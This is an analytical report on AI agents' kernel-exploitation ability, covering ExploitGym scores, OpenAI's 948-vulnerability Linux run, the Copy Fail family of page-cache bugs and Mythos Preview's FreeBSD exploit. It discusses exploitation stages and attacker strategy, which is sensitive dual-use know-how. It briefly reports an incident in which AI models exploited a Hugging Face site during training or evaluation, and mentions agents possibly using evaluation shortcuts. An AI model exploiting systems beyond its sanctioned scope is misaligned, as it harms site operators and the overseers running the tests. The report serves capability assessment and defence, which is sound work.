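Small failure rates compound over a long chain, which partly explains why Opus 4.6 finished only 0.5% of its exploits in ExploitGym, but this can't be the main reason. If it got each of five steps right 92% of the time, as it did on those primitives, it would finish about two thirds of its exploits. A 0.5% finish rate would require a success rate of only about 35% per step, so the steps in ExploitGym must have been much harder for it than the primitives were.

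KASLR isn't the explanation either. The protection was off in the main test, so the agent didn't have to leak an address at all.

A more likely reason is that the primitive tests made several decisions for the agent. Each task named one effect to achieve, and a human or a working exploit had already shown that the bug could produce it. In ExploitGym, the agent has to work out what a bug can give it, choose one of several routes to root, and notice early enough when a route won't work. Opus 4.6 made such decisions poorly when it chose primitives during the building of KEX-bench, and it needed an expert to pick its heap objects in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*.

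In the primitive tests, the agent could also leave the system in a worse state, and the tests for control of execution even required a crash. A full exploit has to keep the machine running at least until it has read the flag, and each primitive has to leave memory in a state that the next step can use. A method that works for a single write may leave the heap unusable for later steps.

The agents had less help in ExploitGym too. They received neither the patch nor any tools made for analysing or exploiting vulnerabilities, whereas the primitive tests included a ready-to-use debugger. The sets of bugs also differ, and some of the 193 kernel bugs may be unexploitable, which would lower every model's score. Unexploitable bugs can explain only a small part of Opus 4.6's result, because GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of the same 193.

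ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress, so some of Opus 4.6's 192 kernel failures may contain good primitives. Nobody seems to have run both kinds of test on the same bugs, which would show where the model stops much more directly than comparing two benchmarks with different tasks. The difference between a partial and a complete exploit matters less to an attacker, though. Wang, Schiller and colleagues note that a skilled person could complete an agent's unfinished work, and a model that builds reliable primitives but chooses badly between them would be quite useful to such a person.

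### Do OpenAI's scores show a trend?

OpenAI has reported ExploitGym scores for several of its later models. The headline scores drop in the middle of this apparent series.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| May, in the ExploitGym paper | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% (120 of 898) |
| June, by OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% |
| June, by OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% |
| November, by OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% |
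| November, by OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% |

The "Cyber" models have extra training for security work, and OpenAI offers them only to approved customers. The June scores appear in Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, and the November scores in 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The first mismatch is that GPT-5.5's June score, reported by OpenAI, is almost twice its May score in the paper. The June score corresponds to 233 successes out of 898, which is more than the 210 flags that GPT-5.5 captured in the paper. Counting every flag as a success would therefore explain most of the gap but not all of it. More time or more attempts per task could explain the rest.

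The test changed between June and November. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and stated in a footnote that all the ExploitGym results came from a "new internal implementation" run in isolated environments with strict monitoring. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber on this version. If the November scores come from the same version, GPT-5.5-Cyber would score below 32.1% on it, compared with 39.5% in June. The apparent decline would then come from the new test, and GPT-5.6-Cyber would be the stronger model.

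OpenAI didn't say in its August announcement whether the tasks, the time limit or the rules for counting successes changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a likely reason for the new environment. The company put strict controls on its training and evaluations after the Hugging Face incident, in which AI models exploited a site where developers share models and data. Tighter isolation could lower scores if it removed shortcuts that agents had been using, but OpenAI hasn't said this happened.

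The November score of 48.5% may also have been calculated differently. No whole number of successes out of 898 tasks gives that score, because 435 rounds to 48.4% and 436 to 48.6%. OpenAI may have used a different number of tasks, averaged several runs, or rounded loosely. Both June scores fit the full set of 898.

Only scores published together can be compared safely. In June, specialised training raised GPT-5.5's score by about 50%. In November, GPT-6 Cyber scored about 50% higher than GPT-5.6 Cyber. The August and November results together show that each of the three Cyber models was better than the one before. But they don't show how much GPT-6 Cyber improved on GPT-5.5-Cyber, and subtracting 39.5 from 48.5 would probably greatly understate the improvement.

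These scores are also weak evidence of how well models exploit the kernel in particular. Kernel bugs make up only 21% of the original set, so a model could reach 48.5% without exploiting any of them. The scores seem to come from runs with the main protections off. In August, OpenAI called Lee and Brumley's V8 test harder than ExploitGym, partly because the V8 test leaves protections such as V8's sandbox on. This implies that OpenAI ran ExploitGym with them off.

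The 22 kernel exploits that GPT-5.5 built in the original test are a low baseline for judging current models, because they came from single two-hour attempts by a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. By November, the agents in *Aftershock* were exploiting 45% of their Android kernel bugs with the usual protections on, compared with GPT-5.5's 11%, although the bugs and conditions were different.

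## What happened when OpenAI ran its models on the whole Linux kernel?

ExploitGym gives an agent a known bug and a program that triggers it. In October 2026, OpenAI gave its agents neither, so they had to search the Linux kernel for bugs, show that the bugs were real, and then try to gain root with them. In a single run, the agents found 948 vulnerabilities that let an ordinary user become root, and drafted patches for them. OpenAI published the results on 4 November.

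OpenAI had not yet released the model it used for the run, but launched it the next day as GPT-6 Cyber, the model that scored 48.5% on ExploitGym. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope researchers set. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), it is a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work. OpenAI rates the model's cyber capabilities as Critical under its own safety framework, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber, and at first offered the model only to a small group of approved customers.

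### How the agents divided the work

The kernel has millions of lines of code, so the agents could not study all of it equally closely. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how they divided the work. Scout agents picked out the parts of the kernel most worth auditing, and analyst agents read those parts and flagged suspicious code. Triage agents started isolated virtual machines and tried to trigger each suspected bug. Exploit agents then tried to use the confirmed bugs to gain root access, and the system drafted patches for people to review.

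Unlike fuzzing, reading code can reveal a mistake that causes no crash. But it produces only a suspicion, whereas a fuzzer finds a bug along with an input that triggers it. The triage agents therefore had much the same task as K-REPRO, the system that wrote triggers for known bugs. They had no patch, but they did have an analyst's account of what was wrong. That account probably helped a good deal, since K-REPRO did much worse without the developer's explanation of the fix.

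Triage also kept false alarms away from the later stages. Language models report many bugs that don't exist, and an exploit agent could waste a lot of money on one of them. Maintainers have limited patience for false alarms, and in the ReproCue study they confirmed few reports that lacked a trigger.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) quotes the news site Axios as reporting that human researchers reviewed the findings before sending vulnerabilities and proposed fixes to the kernel's maintainers. The agents therefore developed the exploits, and people came in at the end to decide what to disclose.

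The agents attacked virtual machines running a standard Linux distribution with its protections on. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not deliberately weaken the machines. According to Leong, the protections included KASLR and SMEP, the processor feature that stops the kernel from running code in a user program's memory. These conditions were harder than those in ExploitGym's main test, which ran with the optional protections off.

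"Standard" can describe a range of machines, because distributions differ in which protections they enable and in whether ordinary users can create user namespaces. Neither Leong nor Radar Digital names the distribution, so it is hard to say how many of the exploits would work on another.

### From 2,308 suspicions to 948 vulnerabilities

Radar Digital gives the fullest set of numbers for the October run.

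| What OpenAI counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the system analysed | 2,308 |
| Vulnerabilities reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct privilege-escalation vulnerabilities behind those exploits | 948 |
| Demonstrated information leaks | 291 |

The triage agents reproduced 75% of the possible flaws. The other 584 probably include many false alarms, but some may be real bugs that the agents couldn't trigger. The agents were most likely to miss race conditions, because a race may not occur even when the agent has understood it correctly.

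All 1,169 exploits worked, but they targeted only 948 distinct vulnerabilities. OpenAI arrived at the lower number by checking which exploits were variants of one another and which fixes they called for. Two analysts may have found the same mistake independently, or one mistake may be reachable through two different system calls, so that a single patch stops both exploits.

Grouping exploits by their fixes would also help with a problem seen in ExploitGym, where agents often gained root through a different bug from the one they started with. If an exploit still works after developers fix the bug it supposedly uses, it must be using another. Radar Digital doesn't describe the procedure in enough detail to show whether OpenAI checked for this.

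Removing duplicates makes it harder to work out a success rate. Dividing 948 by 1,724 gives 55%, but the 948 excludes duplicates and the 1,724 may still include them. If each of the 1,169 exploits started from a different entry among the 1,724, the exploit agents succeeded 68% of the time.

Either figure is far above the 11% of kernel bugs that GPT-5.5 exploited in ExploitGym, and also above the 45% in *Aftershock*. But the comparison overstates the newer model's advantage. Researchers chose the bugs in advance in those studies, while in OpenAI's run the scouts chose where to look, presumably favouring code where a mistake would help an attacker, and triage had already removed the bugs that were hardest to trigger.

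The remaining 555 of the 1,724 reproduced bugs don't necessarily reflect a lack of skill either. Some bugs can only crash the machine, and an ordinary user can't reach others. Some can only disclose memory, which may account for many of the 291 information leaks. A leak alone doesn't give root access, but another exploit may need one to get past KASLR.

It would be useful to know how many of the 948 exploits used an address leak from a second bug, because those exploits stop working when developers fix either bug. Fixing a few widely used leaks could disable many exploits at once, at least until the attacker found another leak. Exploits that get the address from their own bug, or don't need it, would be unaffected.

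These numbers don't estimate how many such vulnerabilities Linux contains, because the scouts skipped some of the code and the analysts surely missed bugs in the rest.

### What each vulnerability cost

The October run cost about $1.21 million in API credits, which OpenAI charges customers for using its models. That is $1,279 per distinct vulnerability, which *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) rounds to $1,280. This average covers the whole process, including the search, the suspected flaws that were not confirmed, and the drafting of patches.

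OpenAI had done a similar run in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Radar Digital gives its results too.

| | July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol | October 2026, GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| API cost | $513,690 | about $1.21 million |
| Distinct privilege-escalation vulnerabilities | 166 | 948 |
| Cost per vulnerability | about $3,095 | about $1,280 |

The October run found 5.7 times as many vulnerabilities as the July run but cost 2.4 times as much. At July's average cost per vulnerability, $1.21 million would have covered about 392, so GPT-6 Cyber found about 2.4 times as many for the same money.

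This may well understate how much better the newer model was. A search usually finds the easy bugs first, so doubling GPT-5.6 Sol's budget would probably have less than doubled its discoveries. By October, developers had also spent another three months fixing bugs. New code added bugs during that time, but hardly enough to explain a difference of this size.

Bot Mutiny reports that both runs used the same research harness, or scaffold. That makes the comparison fairer, since changing the scaffold alone nearly doubled one model's Linux score in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*. But GPT-6 Cyber has special training for security, and its counterpart in the earlier generation was GPT-5.6 Cyber, not Sol. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that training rather than a stronger underlying model.

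The price per vulnerability also depends on what OpenAI charges. If OpenAI halved its API prices, the cost would fall to about $640 without any change in the model's abilities. The price is what matters to someone with a customer's access, but the number of vulnerabilities is a more reliable measure of progress.

The $1.21 million does not include the salaries of the people who built the pipeline and reviewed its results. If an engineer needed half a day to check each vulnerability and its patch, checking all 948 would take about 474 working days, or around two years for one person. At $100 an hour, this would add $400 to the cost of each vulnerability, nearly a third more. An attacker could skip most of this work because they wouldn't need a patch or a careful report.

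Google's base reward for a kernelCTF exploit was $21,337 under the rules described earlier, nearly 17 times the average cost of $1,280 in OpenAI's run. A reward isn't a production cost, and a kernelCTF entry has to work on a machine Google chooses, but $1,280 pays for very little of an expert's time.

An average cost can hide a wide spread. A simple missing permission check might have cost a hundred dollars to find and exploit, and a difficult race condition many thousands. A few hundred cheap bugs and a few dozen expensive ones could add up to the same total as bugs that all cost about the same. Working out what the hard stages cost would require the price of each exploit and a description of what it had to do.

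Reports differ on how long the run took. *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες* (Amprazis, 2026), a Greek news report, gives 30 hours, while Radar Digital refers to ten days of "execution and analysis". Both could be right if the agents ran for 30 hours and people spent most of the remaining time on the results, but neither outlet says so. A 30-hour run would have cost about $40,000 an hour, which is possible only with a great many agents working at once.

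### Ten techniques the experts did not know

OpenAI also examined a sample of 166 exploits. Radar Digital reports that the sample contained at least ten exploitation techniques that were new even to the outside experts OpenAI consulted. OpenAI has kept the details private for security reasons.

This bears on an old doubt about whether language models can do more than recombine known exploit techniques. Kernel exploit developers have published a lot of their work, and a model may have read most of it in training. If it only recombines what it has read, it will be stuck when no known technique fits. PrimSynth's dependence on finished exploits and Opus 4.6's trouble with published heap methods are both consistent with that doubt.

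Ten unfamiliar techniques are hard to reconcile with the strong form of that view. The experts might have missed one method described somewhere obscure, but they are less likely to have missed ten. Other developers may know some of the techniques and keep them secret, as people who sell or use exploits often do. That would make the techniques less original, but it wouldn't explain how the model learned them, since secret methods are seldom in the training data. The model may have discovered some of them by trial and error during its security training, in which case it was reusing its own recipes in October.

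How original the techniques are depends on what OpenAI counts as a technique. An agent might have found that a little-known part of the kernel can replace the part experts normally use in a known attack. The kernel contains an enormous number of candidates, and an agent with the source code and a test machine can keep searching through them. Such a finding would be new and useful, but the attack would still follow an existing plan. An agent might instead have found a way to exploit a kind of bug that experts had considered unexploitable, which would be more original. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth while the details remain secret.

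Much human research in this field is also modest, and often replaces one step of an older technique because a new protection has blocked it. If the agents did the same, a heap defence that relies on blocking known methods will hold for less time than its designers hoped. The agents in *Aftershock* also used some apparently new techniques, so the evidence doesn't come only from OpenAI's run.

The ten techniques found in the sample of 166 exploits can't simply be scaled up to about 57 for all 948, because a good technique works on many bugs and the same ones would keep turning up. The sample is also consistent with the sceptics being right about most exploits. If each of the ten techniques appeared in only one or two of the 166, around nine tenths of the exploits used methods the experts recognised.

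Radar Digital doesn't say which run the sample came from. The sample is the same size as the total number of vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited in July, though this may be a coincidence. Slashdot's quotation from Axios attributes the techniques to the model used in the October run. But if OpenAI examined the exploits from July, the older model had already gone beyond the published recipes, even though it wasn't the company's dedicated security model.

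### How many of the 948 needed the hard stages?

Neither OpenAI's headline figures nor Radar Digital's account breaks down the 948 vulnerabilities by type. This is the most important gap for judging how well the model handles heap shaping and races, because exploiting a logic bug may require neither. Getting root with KASLR and SMEP enabled doesn't show that the model can handle them, since a logic bug exploit can avoid those protections too.

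Hu and colleagues put memory corruption at 70% of publicly catalogued kernel vulnerabilities. If the 948 had the same mix, about 660 of them would be memory corruption bugs. The true share could be lower because people and fuzzers found most of the catalogued bugs, and fuzzers mainly detect bugs that cause crashes. Analyst agents read code, so they should find relatively more logic bugs. The share could be higher because a triage agent can confirm memory corruption more easily, using a detector.

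Even on the pessimistic guess that only one in ten of the vulnerabilities needed heap shaping, the run would contain about 95 such exploits, which is a lot of evidence of skill. By comparison, GPT-5.5 built 22 kernel exploits of all kinds in ExploitGym, and the agents in *Aftershock* built 17. It would be strange if almost none of the 948 ways to root that the system found involved the heap, given how common heap errors are in the kernel.

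The same reasoning works less well for race conditions. They are rarer, and the pipeline could drop one at several stages. An analyst has to work out the right order of events, a triage agent has to make it happen, and an exploit agent has to make it happen often. A run with 948 successes could therefore include only a few hard races.

The reliability of OpenAI's exploits is also unknown. Radar Digital doesn't report a success rate or whether the machine kept running afterwards. An exploit might count as working even if it gains root once in twenty attempts and crashes the machine on the other nineteen. Measuring reliability would cost little compared with the run itself, and OpenAI could publish the distribution of results without revealing how any of the exploits works.

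It would also help to know how many vulnerabilities both runs found. Some of the 166 from July were presumably still unfixed in October. If GPT-6 Cyber found nearly all of those again, it probably found nearly everything this kind of search can find. If it found only a few, each run had sampled a much larger pool of bugs, and a third run would find hundreds more.

### The state of the fixes

At the end of OpenAI's ten days of runs and analysis, 61 of the 948 vulnerabilities (about 6%) had fixes in the kernel. Developers were preparing patches for another 43 and discussing 299 in public. Radar Digital notes that these numbers partly reflect the Linux community's own work, not just OpenAI's.

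*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) states that about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, which matches the 299. The word "patched" in the headline is premature because the system had drafted a patch for every vulnerability, but most of the drafts had not reached the kernel. If the three groups don't overlap, 545 vulnerabilities had no fix, no patch in preparation and no public discussion.

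Other people had evidently noticed some of the public third independently, so not all 948 bugs were zero-days known only to OpenAI. This makes the discovery somewhat less impressive but barely affects the exploitation, because people discussing a bug on a mailing list rarely explain how to gain root with it. It also means that others could find the remaining vulnerabilities, even though OpenAI has kept quiet about them.

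By early November, OpenAI had forwarded hundreds of reports and proposed patches, starting with the most serious. It is handling the rest with partners through an initiative called Patch the Planet. In one project described by OpenAI, the security company Trail of Bits built a system that uses patterns from old vulnerabilities to look for similar mistakes elsewhere. There too, engineers confirm the strongest findings by hand.

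There seems to be no later count of the fixes, so nobody outside the effort can say how many of the 948 remained open in early December 2026. More than 61 vulnerabilities have almost certainly been fixed by now, given the patches already in preparation. But the maintainers had a heavy load before OpenAI's reports arrived. TechSpot (2026) put the number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed per kernel release at nearly 2,000 in September, up from about 500.

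## Did the AI-found root exploits of 2026 need the hard stages?

Three root exploits for Linux, nicknamed Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, became public within two weeks in the spring of 2026. News coverage linked all three to AI. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Dirty Frag, Copy Fail, Fragnesia*, wrote that they showed how AI tools "can pry open security holes with just a prompt or two". Kernel exploits have traditionally needed heap shaping, a race or both, but none of these three depends on winning a race or needs much control of the heap. They are therefore little evidence that AI has mastered these stages.

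### A bug class with a short route to root

Linux keeps copies of recently used file data in memory because memory is much faster than a disk. Programs that read or run the same file normally share one cached copy. An ordinary user can read many files that only root may change, including some that the system trusts. Each of the three exploits makes the kernel alter its cached copy of such a file. *Copy Fail and Its Descendants* (Rice, 2026) traces the whole class to kernel code that modified data in place, to save time, without checking whether it belonged to a shared cached file.

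The attacker has little need to shape the heap or leak an address, because the kernel locates the cached copy by itself.

In *dirtyfrag*, Kim (2026) describes Dirty Frag as a deterministic logic bug, so it does not depend on timing, and says the kernel keeps running if the exploit fails. A developer can therefore learn a lot from a few runs.

Clean-up is also easier, because the attacker has no damaged kernel objects to repair. But an attacker still can't ignore it. Kim warns that the altered copies stay in memory until someone clears the cache or restarts the machine, and Rice notes that altering a widely used program in this way can crash production software.

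The official categories for these bugs can be misleading. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the categories of Dirty Frag's two vulnerabilities as "write-what-where condition" and "out-of-bounds write", which sound like ordinary memory errors. If other bugs of this kind have similar labels, the number of memory-corruption entries in a catalogue overstates how many bugs need heap shaping. The estimate that about 660 of OpenAI's 948 vulnerabilities were memory corruption would then be a weaker guide to how many needed heap shaping.

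### Copy Fail and the hour of scanning

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) was a flaw in the kernel's cryptography code that had gone unnoticed for nine years. The South Korean security company Theori disclosed it on 29 April 2026. Theori (2026) says its researchers found the flaw in one hour by combining their expertise with Xint Code, its AI system for analysing code.

According to Theori's disclosure page, *Copy Fail*, the hour was the time Xint Code took to scan the cryptography code, and the scan also found other serious bugs. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that the scan needed only one operator prompt and no custom software around the system.

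That prompt drew on a good deal of human knowledge. Antiy's *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) traces the idea to Taeyang Lee, a Theori researcher who had studied this part of the kernel for kernelCTF. Lee suspected that ordinary users could get cached file data into the cryptography code in a way its developers had not intended, and pointed Xint Code to that possibility. The cryptography code makes up at most a few per cent of the kernel's more than 30 million lines, so the hint ruled out nearly all of the code that Xint Code might have had to search.

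Xint Code still had to find the flaw, which came from three changes developers made between 2011 and 2017, each reasonable by itself. Antiy points out that the flaw caused no crash for fuzzers to detect. InfoQ suggests that human reviewers missed it because they mostly check whether such code gets the cryptography right, not where the memory it writes to came from.

Antiy's claim that an AI system could not have come up with Taeyang Lee's idea seems too strong. InfoQ describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found five Linux vulnerabilities by having Claude Code go through the kernel's source files one by one, with no custom tools. In OpenAI's October run, agents chose which code to examine. Neither case shows that Xint Code would have found Copy Fail without the hint, but Theori could test this by repeating the scan with a vaguer prompt and a model trained before the disclosure.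 The scan would take about an hour.

It is less clear who wrote the exploit. Rice says AI was the main author of both the original exploit and the disclosure. In CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop*, Tim Becker, a senior researcher at Theori, says AI helped write the disclosure site and blog post, and Theori's teams reviewed all the material for accuracy. His quoted remarks don't cover who wrote the exploit.

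Theori does not say how long the exploit took to develop. The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* describes it as "a very stable and straightforward exploit" and says it was developed after the hour of scanning. The same program worked without changes on all four Linux distributions Theori tested. Its length, 732 bytes, attracted a lot of attention, but Rice points out that part of the program was compressed and the rest shortened in ways that made it harder to read. The small size therefore makes the exploit look simpler than it is, though it is still simpler than one that has to shape the heap.

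### Dirty Frag may owe little to AI

Dirty Frag consists of two vulnerabilities in the kernel's networking code, CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, published it on 7 May. Rice includes it among the bugs found with AI assistance but gives no source, and Kim's description doesn't mention AI. But Kim says Copy Fail, which AI helped find, was the reason for starting the research, so AI contributed at least indirectly.

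According to *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026), Kim saw at once that the fixes for Copy Fail were insufficient and shared a patch on the day it became public. Rice dates Kim's private report to 29 or 30 April and says a second researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, reported the vulnerability on 30 April. Both could have started earlier, because the fix for Copy Fail had been in the public kernel code since 1 April. Still, two reports so close together suggest that the first example made the next one much easier to find, whether or not either researcher used AI.

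Neither of Kim's two bugs was enough to gain root on every system. One needs a permission that Ubuntu sometimes withholds from ordinary users. The other needs a component that most distributions leave out but Ubuntu loads by default. With both bugs, Kim could gain root on every major distribution tested.

Antiy's *Thinking of “Attack Primitive” Based on Dirty Frag Vulnerability Discovery Process* (2026) suggests that Kim first chose an effect to look for, a write to cached files, and then searched the kernel for flaws that would provide it without a race. This is Antiy's interpretation, not Kim's own account, but it fits the result. Searching this way is a skill, because it lets a researcher avoid the hard stages before writing any exploit code.

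### Fragnesia: eight days at most

The evidence that AI was involved is stronger for Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300). Help Net Security's *Fragnesia* reports that William Bowling of the security company Zellic found it with the help of the company's agentic auditing tool. *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (James, 2026) quotes the disclosure, which credits Bowling "with the V12 team". V12 is also the name of a tool that Zellic introduced in September 2025 for auditing Solidity, a language for blockchain programs (Zellic, 2025). If Bowling used a version of that tool, its use had been extended from blockchain programs to the Linux kernel in under eight months.

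A fix for one of the Dirty Frag bugs accidentally opened the path that Fragnesia uses. Kim's analysis of Fragnesia, posted to a security mailing list, dates that fix to 5 May, and the V12 team published its exploit on 13 May. The team therefore had at most eight days to find and exploit the path, although Bowling may already have known about an older flaw that the fix exposed. Neither the disclosure nor Help Net Security distinguishes Bowling's work from the tool's.

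The disclosure describes a logic bug that requires no race condition, but it also calls one repeated step of the exploit a "race". The term is probably imprecise, since researchers at the security company Wiz, quoted by Help Net Security, describe the effect as deterministic.

Kim found that the V12 team's proposed patch closed one path to the bug but missed others. Exploiting a bug can require less understanding than fixing it, because an exploit needs only one path that works.

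### What the exploits say about skill

Copy Fail is strong evidence that AI can help people find kernel bugs that experts and fuzzers have missed for years. Fragnesia supports this, though it is uncertain how much the tool contributed. All three cases also involved choosing bugs with a short route to root, and people made most of the visible choices. Taeyang Lee picked the code to search, and Kim looked for more bugs of the same type.

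These cases are weak evidence for or against a model's ability to shape the heap or win races. A model that couldn't arrange the heap at all might still write an exploit for Copy Fail, so success there wouldn't separate it from a much more skilled model. Better evidence has to come from bugs such as GhostLock, a use-after-free, and it must be clear how much of the exploit AI wrote.

The V12 team's next discovery, PinTheft (CVE-2026-43494), is a partial exception. It also ends by altering a cached file, but Rice explains that it does so through memory that the kernel has released but still uses. The exploit therefore depends on what the kernel does next with that memory, which is closer to the difficulty of traditional kernel exploits. Rice calls V12 an AI-assisted research organisation but doesn't say what AI did in this case.

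The number of public exploits is even less informative. CyberScoop reported hundreds of them within five days of Copy Fail's disclosure, and Rice later counted more than 300 repositories. Rice's company, VulnCheck, found that over 85% of those it reviewed were copies or only added things like coloured output. Some of the rest rewrote the exploit in other programming languages or adapted it to older software, which is useful but requires no new way of exploiting the kernel.

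### An attacker needs only one easy bug

Attackers have no reason to care whether an exploit was difficult to develop. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within days of its disclosure. If AI can find enough bugs, attackers can skip the ones that are hard to exploit, so skill at finding and choosing bugs partly replaces skill at exploiting them.

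Suppose, for illustration, that only 2% of privilege-escalation bugs are easy, meaning that exploiting them requires neither heap shaping nor winning a race. Among ten such bugs, the chance of at least one easy one is 18%. Among 100, it is 87%. The 948 vulnerabilities that Kovacs reports from OpenAI's run would include about 19 easy ones. Real bugs aren't independent, since finding one often leads to others like it, but the calculation shows why a large increase in discovery can matter more to an attacker than a moderate improvement in exploitation.

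The attacker still has to recognise which bugs are easy to exploit. Models have been poor at the related task of choosing a primitive. When KEX-bench was being built, Opus 4.6 often misjudged which one would be worth pursuing. Mistakes may matter less when choosing between bugs, because an agent can try each one briefly and keep the first exploit that works. Theori also advertises that Xint Code ranks its findings and describes their likely impact, so some of the sorting is already automatic.

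*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* predicts that much important research will soon consist of pointing an agent at source code and typing "find me zero days". The discovery of Copy Fail came fairly close to this, except that the prompt included an expert hint. An attacker without Taeyang Lee's experience could now take a similar hint from the published bugs, as Kim did.

A difficult bug can also become easy for others to exploit once someone publishes an exploit. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) has nine entries and marks two, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll, as actively exploited. Bad Epoll is the difficult race that Chung exploited. Exploit code for it was public, so its use in attacks doesn't show that the attackers, or any AI they used, could have worked out how to win the race themselves.

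Relying on easy bugs has limits. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, warned that when someone finds a bug with AI, "100 other people also found it with AI", Vaughan-Nichols reports. Developers may then fix it before an attacker can make much use of it. The attacker also needs a bug that works on a particular machine, and there may be no easy one left if the machine's owner patches quickly and has switched off unused parts of the kernel.

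## Do the results hold against hardened systems?

Success on one kernel doesn't always carry over to another. In KEX-bench, Opus 4.6 did far worse on Windows than on Linux. Protections also vary from machine to machine, so when a company reports that its model broke into a "hardened" system, readers can tell little from that word about which protections the model had to overcome.

### The dispute over FreeBSD

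FreeBSD is an open-source operating system that runs mostly on servers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model found a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD's file server, which runs inside the kernel. The model then wrote an exploit that gives root access to anyone who can reach the server over the network, even without an account. It had no human help after the initial request to find bugs and write exploits for them.

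The bug is an overflow on the stack, the memory in which a running function keeps its own data. Two protections usually hinder exploits of such bugs. One is KASLR, which FreeBSD lacks. The other is a stack canary, a secret value next to a function's data. Before the function ends, the kernel checks whether an overflow has changed this value. FreeBSD adds canaries only to functions that hold certain kinds of data, and the faulty function wasn't one of them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that none of the usual protections applied.

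In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, the Arizona State researchers objected that without these protections, an attacker needs little more than a working memory error. They were discussing a different exploit for the same bug, one that the security company Calif had obtained from Claude nine days before Anthropic's announcement. According to Calif's *MAD Bugs*, the work started from FreeBSD's published description of the bug and took about eight hours, including four of Claude's working time. In the 44 prompts that Calif published, its researcher told Claude that the job should be easy without KASLR and directed it to an earlier exploit for ideas. A reader commented that AI could now do what exploit developers did in the 1990s.

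The objection applies equally to Mythos Preview's exploit. An attack on FreeBSD can't show that a model is able to leak a kernel address or get past a canary. This exploit also didn't depend on a race, and it required no heap shaping because the overflow was on the stack.

Weak defences don't explain the difference between the two models, since both faced the same ones. Carlini and colleagues note that Mythos Preview exploited this bug without human guidance, whereas Opus 4.6 had needed it, presumably a reference to Calif's work. Calif's researcher may have stepped in more often than necessary, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

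flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* makes a separate complaint. Developers had fixed the same mistake in related code in 2007, and the blog argues that Mythos Preview merely remembered that fix. If so, the discovery is less impressive, but a fix doesn't come with an exploit.

### What Mythos Preview managed on Linux

Anthropic's Linux results partly support the critics. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a number of memory errors in Linux, many of which an outsider could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. They attribute this to Linux's layers of protection. The FreeBSD success therefore didn't extend to the same kind of attack on Linux. An unreleased Anthropic model did manage such an attack, so this limit doesn't apply to all models.

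Mythos Preview did much better when it started from an ordinary user account. It produced nearly a dozen Linux exploits that each combined two, three or four vulnerabilities. In one, it used the first vulnerability to get past KASLR, the second to read kernel data and the third to write to freed memory, after arranging the heap so that the write landed on something useful. These exploits are much better evidence of the skills that the FreeBSD case didn't require.

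In another trial, by Anthropic, the model received a list of 100 known Linux memory errors from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and gained root with more than half of them. That is far better than its 6% success rate on ExploitGym's kernel tasks, but here it chose which bugs to exploit and could use other bugs as well.

Carlini and colleagues state that all the exploits they discuss worked on "the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". Since these include the FreeBSD exploit, "all defenses" can only mean the defences that a system happens to have. The two Linux exploits they explain in detail also fit the description poorly, because both need a networking permission that, as they point out, most hardened machines don't give to ordinary users. They say they have equally complex exploits that don't need it. When Wang and colleagues switched on KASLR in ExploitGym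 and closed a common route to such permissions, only a third of the kernel exploits still worked.

### Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, tried to make conditions more realistic. *FrontierCyber* describes its benchmark, which uses real phones, routers, databases and other software, with no planted bugs and no hints about where to look. The model gets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and proves success by recovering a hidden value. Irregular keeps the normal defences where the test setup allows it.

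In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
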